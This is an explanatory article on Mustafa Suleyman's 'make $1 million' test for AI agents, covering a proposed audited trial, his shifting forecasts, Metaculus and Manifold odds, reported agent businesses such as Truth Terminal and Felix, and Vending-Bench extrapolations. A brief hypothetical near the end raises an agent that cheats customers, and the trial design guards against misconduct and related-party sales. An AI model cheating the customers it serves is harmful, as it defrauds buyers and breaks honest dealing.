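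Both groups would follow the same rules on help. An assistant could sign documents, pass identity checks and handle parcels for a fixed hourly charge, but could not give business advice. The organiser could stop any illegal or harmful act. If the act was on the registered list of misconduct, the run would count as a failure.

An auditor would have direct access to the bank, platform and payment accounts, and would check for sales between related parties. Trading would end on a date fixed in advance. The auditor would then wait 60 days for refunds, disputed payments and late bills, and value any unsold stock at the price a clearance buyer offers. A pass would require $1 million in net profit, the strictest of the three readings of "make $1 million".

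Most agents would probably miss that target, so the trial also needs smaller milestones:

| Milestone | What counts |
|---|---|
| First sale to a stranger | An order from someone with no connection to the trial, not refunded by the end of the 60 days |
| Break-even | Revenue covers all costs, including advertising, assistants and the model or seller |
| Doubling | Net profit of $100,000 |
| Pass | Net profit of $1 million |

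The organiser would report the median profit and how many of the ten runs in each group reached each milestone. The average could hide losses. If nine agents lost everything and one ended with $1 million, the average balance would still be $100,000.

With ten runs in each group, the trial could detect only large differences. If five people and no agents doubled their money, the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level, but four people and no agents would fall just short. Ten copies of one model may also choose similar products and compete with one another, which would make them weaker evidence than ten independent attempts. The auditor should record such overlaps.

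The full trial would put $2 million at risk. An organiser could first run a pilot with 20 shops and $5,000 each, for a total of $100,000, the sum Suleyman would give a single agent. The pilot would test whether agents can reach strangers and break even. Doubling the money would show less in the pilot than in the full trial, because at a profit of $5 per order, doubling $5,000 takes 1,000 orders and doubling $100,000 takes 20,000.

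## Forecasts of when an agent will pass

Suleyman has predicted several times since 2023 that an agent would pass, but none had done so by his earliest target dates. Users of public forecasting sites have been much more doubtful, and their doubts grew between 2025 and 2026 on the busier of the two main questions.

### Suleyman's dates

In June 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Suleyman expected AI to pass his test within two years. In July he wrote, more cautiously, that such a system "could be as little as two years away", which is an earliest date rather than a deadline.

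In his book, published in September 2023, Suleyman expected an agent to succeed "with a few minor human interventions within the next year", or by about September 2024, according to a quotation in *Book review*, a review on the forum LessWrong. He thought an agent would probably pass fully autonomously within three to five years, between 2026 and 2028. In their summary of the book, Suleyman and Bhaskar similarly put artificial capable intelligence two to five years away.

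Nobody documented a pass in 2024, with or without help. The two-year period in the July essay ended on 14 July 2025. AI Village's four merchandise stores finished their contest the next day with a combined profit of $255. The forecast range for a fully autonomous pass ends in 2028.

In March 2024, the World Economic Forum (2024) reported that Suleyman expected AI to do the task cheaply within a decade, perhaps with open-source models. This forecast is compatible with his earlier dates, since an expensive first pass could come years before a cheap one.

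Suleyman returned to the subject in December 2025, when the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis interviewed him on the podcast Moonshots. According to the summary *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), he expected agents to pass within two years, or by about the end of 2027. But TeamDay's *Mustafa Suleiman on the Coming Age of AI Agents* quotes him as saying only that this was "within view" in the next couple of years, and Diamandis writes that Suleyman expected the abilities to "come into view by 2027". Neither phrase means that agents will have passed by then, so the firmer forecast may be the summariser's own.

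Suleyman made the boldest forecast in a February 2026 interview with the Financial Times, saying that models would pass the test that year, according to Stellar Moments' unofficial summary. He pointed to agents already in use, including one that the summary calls "Claudebot". This was probably Clawdbot, an earlier name for OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate its owner's computer and accounts. No pass had been documented by early December, when all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' latest trial had lost money.

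In 2023 Suleyman thought an agent might pass in two years, and at the end of 2025 he still thought it would take about two years. He has been too optimistic about agents that earn money, and he runs a business that sells AI. But he was too pessimistic about the cost of running models, which fell about a hundredfold in two years. He admitted on Moonshots that he had been completely wrong to expect it to stay high.

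He expected commercial success to come before scientific discovery because business work leaves plenty of records for models to learn from, and people can correct the models as they go. This argument is convincing for bookkeeping or answering customers, but weaker for finding a product that strangers want, because a seller's records contain little about people who never visited the shop.

### The Metaculus question

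Metaculus is a site that combines its users' estimates of the probability of future events. Its question *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* opened in April 2024. The question uses Suleyman's 2023 instruction, including the retail platform, the time limit of a few months and the $100,000 investment, and has a deadline of 1 January 2030.

| Date | Probability of a pass before 2030 | Forecasters |
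|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 17.8% | 58 |
| November 2025 | 13% | 64 |
| June 2026 | 8% | 79 |

Part of this decline is due to there being less time left. If the 17.8% reflected an equal chance of a pass in every month until 2030, the probability would have fallen to about 14% by June 2026 without anyone changing their mind. The rest of the fall, from 14% to 8%, happened because forecasters became more pessimistic or because newcomers were more pessimistic than earlier forecasters. Models were repeatedly setting records in simulated businesses during this time, so the forecasters apparently gave those records little weight.

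The forecasters also disagreed widely. In July 2025, Metaculus showed a range of 8% to 61% for the chance of a pass by 2030, presumably the middle half of the estimates. If so, at least a quarter of the forecasters thought a pass more likely than not. By June 2026, the law, the pace at which agents improve, and whether such a business can be profitable were among the factors listed as making a pass less likely. Growing collaboration between people and AI was listed as making it more likely.

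Spreading the 8% evenly over the remaining three and a half years gives a little over a 1% chance that an agent would pass in the second half of 2026. Suleyman had said in February that an agent would pass that year.

### How the criteria change the probability

A yes on Manifold's question about the $1 million test required a credible article, research paper or company blog post reporting a pass by August 2026. The market stood at 15% in April 2025, with 11 traders. In June 2026, Accrue, a site that lists such markets, still showed 15%, with 12 traders. The amount traded seems to have risen only from 389 to 410 units of play money in those 14 months, so the forecast stayed the same because almost nobody was trading.

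The two sites' figures for June 2026 are hard to reconcile, because Manifold's 15% covered roughly the next two months while Metaculus' 8% covered more than three years. Manifold allows 12 months of trading and Metaculus only a few, but this would explain the gap only if news was about to come out of an agent that had passed by trading for longer than Metaculus allows, and there was no sign of that. The Metaculus figure comes from more people and is much more believable. No known case met Manifold's conditions by the deadline, so under its rules the market should resolve as "no".

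Two other Manifold markets show how much the wording matters:

| What an AI agent has to do | Deadline | Probability | Date of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make $1 million on a retail platform in a few months from $100,000 | End of 2029 | 8% | June 2026 |
| Make $1 million in net income in 12 months from at most $100,000 | August 2026 | 15% | June 2026 |
| Earn over $10,000 from at most $100, without trading or gambling | End of 2025 | 11% | December 2025 |
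| Earn over 10% by betting on prediction markets | End of 2026 | 88% | 2026 |

The Manifold question *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading* requires a hundredfold return, though on a very small sum. It excludes trading and betting because anyone could run many agents and wait for one to get lucky. The earnings must also come from voluntary transactions, so theft doesn't count.

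Manifold's *Will an AI agent run a profitable (>10% ROI) prediction market portfolio* has none of these protections. Any agent can satisfy it, play money counts, and a bad agent can succeed by luck. The market's creator claims to be such an agent. The 88% forecast therefore mostly reflects how many agents are expected to try.

Suleyman's January 2026 wording has the same weakness, because it allows gambling. Someone willing to lose enough money on gambling agents could get one to pass at any time. Two people who agree completely about what agents can do can therefore still put the probability of a pass at 8% and 90%.

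### Claims that an agent has already passed

Diamandis argues that the test "is already being passed". In Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, he gives the example of Truth Terminal, an AI agent that the researcher Andy Ayrey released on X in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. The agent began promoting GOAT, a meme coin (a cryptocurrency based on a joke). The total value of all GOAT coins rose above $800 million, and the agent's wallet grew from $50,000 to more than $1 million.

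That is a return multiple of at least 20, but it doesn't pass the 2023 test. Truth Terminal had no shop and sold no product. Diamandis doesn't explain how the $50,000 turned into $1 million, how long it took, or which decisions Ayrey made. The $1 million was the market value of a wallet, not cash. If the wallet held mostly GOAT, selling a large amount would have lowered the price. The coin was valuable because people found it entertaining that an AI was promoting it, and few later agents can count on the same interest.

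Felix, an OpenClaw agent that the entrepreneur Nat Eliason set up and told to earn money, had the largest documented sales of any agent in 2026. Mixergy's *How Nat Eliason’s OpenClaw earned $177,417* describes sales of nearly $200,000 in about two months from products, services and software for other people's agents. Eliason asked Felix for a product it could make entirely by itself, and it built a website overnight.

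If Felix kept selling at this rate, it would reach $1 million in sales in about ten months. It could make $1 million in net income within Manifold's 12 months if its costs stayed below about a sixth of its revenue. Digital products make this easier because they tie up no money in stock. But Mixergy doesn't report costs, so the profit is unknown. Sales may also fall once the novelty wears off. Felix calls Eliason its "human co-founder", so Eliason may well have made decisions that Manifold's rule would require the agent to make.

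*Non-Coder Gives OpenClaw Agent $100* (2026) makes a similar claim about a smaller business. Robbie Houston, who is not a programmer, gave his agent Ron $100 and 90 days to make $20,000. After 13 days, Ron had launched a paid online community with $8,374 in monthly subscriptions. Ron did the research and wrote the advertising, and Houston clicked the buttons Ron told him to. The account relies on Houston's own podcast interview. The subscriptions would bring in about $100,000 over a full year, but only if members kept paying.

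Less successful owners are less likely to appear on a podcast. *30 days building with ClawdBot* describes more than 12 projects started with an agent called Claw, one of which made a single sale. In Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, an agent called Tally has $100 and 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue, mainly by selling a $39 guide to running a similar agent. Reaching that target from the guide alone would take 257 sales. On its second day, Tally had 24 visitors and no buyers.

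| Agent | Starting money | Reported result | Period | Known human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | $50,000 | Wallet worth over $1 million | Unknown | A grant from an investor |
| Felix | Unknown | Nearly $200,000 in revenue | About 2 months | A human co-founder |
| Ron | $100 | $8,374 a month in subscriptions | 13 days | Clicking as directed |
| Claw | Unknown | $47 in revenue, $411 a month in overhead | 30 days | The owner worked with it |
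| Tally | $100 | $0 | First 2 days | Setting up accounts |

None of these accounts reports a net profit. As with AI Village's stores, much of the appeal of Felix, Ron and Tally comes from their being AI agents. Felix and Tally sell to people who want an agent of their own, a market that is small compared with ordinary retail and is getting crowded. Tally found another AI that had been selling similar kits for about 200 days and still had no revenue.

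Felix's case suggests that the first credible claim of a pass might come from a person with some following who lets an agent sell digital products, helps with some of the decisions, and reports the revenue. Suleyman's version, in which the agent designs a physical product and has a factory make it, is much harder and will probably come later.

### Extrapolating the Vending-Bench record

Forecasters could extrapolate from the record scores on Vending-Bench 2 instead of relying on opinion. The best average balance about doubled in eight months, from $5,478 in November 2025 to $11,182 in July 2026. It would have to double about two and a half more times to reach the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates for a strong human strategy. At the same pace, it would get there in a little over 19 months, in early 2028.

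The result depends heavily on the choice of end point and on the shape of the curve. Astra's $15,515 in September 2026 makes the growth look faster. And the five record scores fit a straight line, which adds the same number of dollars each month, about as well as they fit steady doubling:

| Scores used | $63,000 if the record keeps doubling | $63,000 if it rises by the same amount each month |
|---|---|---|
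| November 2025 to July 2026 | Early 2028 | Summer 2032 |
| November 2025 to September 2026 | Autumn 2027 | Summer 2030 |

Forecasts based on the same few scores therefore differ by almost five years. The later dates may be more realistic, because the simulator limits how much one machine can sell, and progress should slow as agents approach that limit. But a new model could improve the record suddenly, as Astra did.

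These dates are not forecasts of when an agent will pass the $1 million test, because an agent could reach $63,000 in the simulator without having to find any customers.

Live trials are the right data for such a forecast, but those run online have produced too few sales to show a trend. If Andon Labs repeats its December trial with the same money and time, profit per business could become the first data series useful for forecasting.

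### The case for an early pass

Suleyman and Diamandis are the best-known people who expect an agent to pass soon. They can point to rapid progress in the abilities this requires. Agents struggled to publish a T-shirt in 2025, but by the end of 2026 they had built whole websites.

The number of attempts is a better argument, because one success is enough. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, about 700 attempts would give an even chance of at least one pass. The attempts don't all need to start with $100,000, since Manifold's rule allows any smaller sum. Thousands of people can afford to give an agent $100, and Diamandis encourages his readers to do so. But a tiny budget makes each attempt less likely to pass.

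Access to payments and shops is also improving. Bottleneck Labs was able to give Saul a bank account and a virtual card, although technical faults kept Saul from using the card. In July 2025, Metaculus gave a 95% chance that an AI shopping service would be in significant commercial use by the end of 2026. Shops that want agents as customers have a reason to let them through bot checks. This helps agents buy supplies more than it helps them sell to people.

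Cheaper models would help too. Each agent in the seven-model trial cost about $135 per day. At that rate, six months would cost roughly $25,000, a quarter of the starting money in Suleyman's test. Another large fall in prices would make this cost negligible.

### The case for a late pass

Competition is the obstacle that better models are least likely to remove. Anyone can rent the model that finds a profitable product, so other agents can soon find the same product and sell it for less. As agents improve, each one also faces stronger competitors. A tenfold return in a few months requires an advantage that rivals lack, such as a brand, an exclusive supplier or a large audience, and a new business usually has none of these. A very early agent might still succeed before the others catch up.

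Agents also face delays because platforms require verified sellers and restrict automation, and because a person or company has to answer for whatever the agent does. In SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Petersson says that Luna sometimes struggled with permits and other legal matters. A cautious company may leave so many decisions to a person that a profit would not count as the agent's own.

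The people who run live trials are more cautious than Suleyman. After Saul's day, Bottleneck Labs answered "Not yet" to whether a frontier agent could produce real business results. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Petersson sees Andon Market as proof that businesses shouldn't give AI full control. The article also gives the shop's loss after four months as $62,000. That conflicts with later reports that just over $60,000 was still in the account, so the writer may have mistaken the remaining money for the loss.

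Finally, nobody has yet funded a serious attempt. Andon Market had the right starting sum, but it is a street shop, and its founders never expected it to make much money. *Make Me a Million-Bench* has the right goal, but each business starts with $1,000, so an agent would have to multiply its money by a thousand. A large AI company could easily afford a proper trial, and a pass would be excellent publicity. But a failure would be embarrassing, and an agent that cheated customers would be worse.

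Someone with an agent that could multiply money by ten might use it secretly, because publishing the method would attract imitators. An agent could therefore pass well before the public hears of it, and both forecasting questions depend on somebody reporting the pass.
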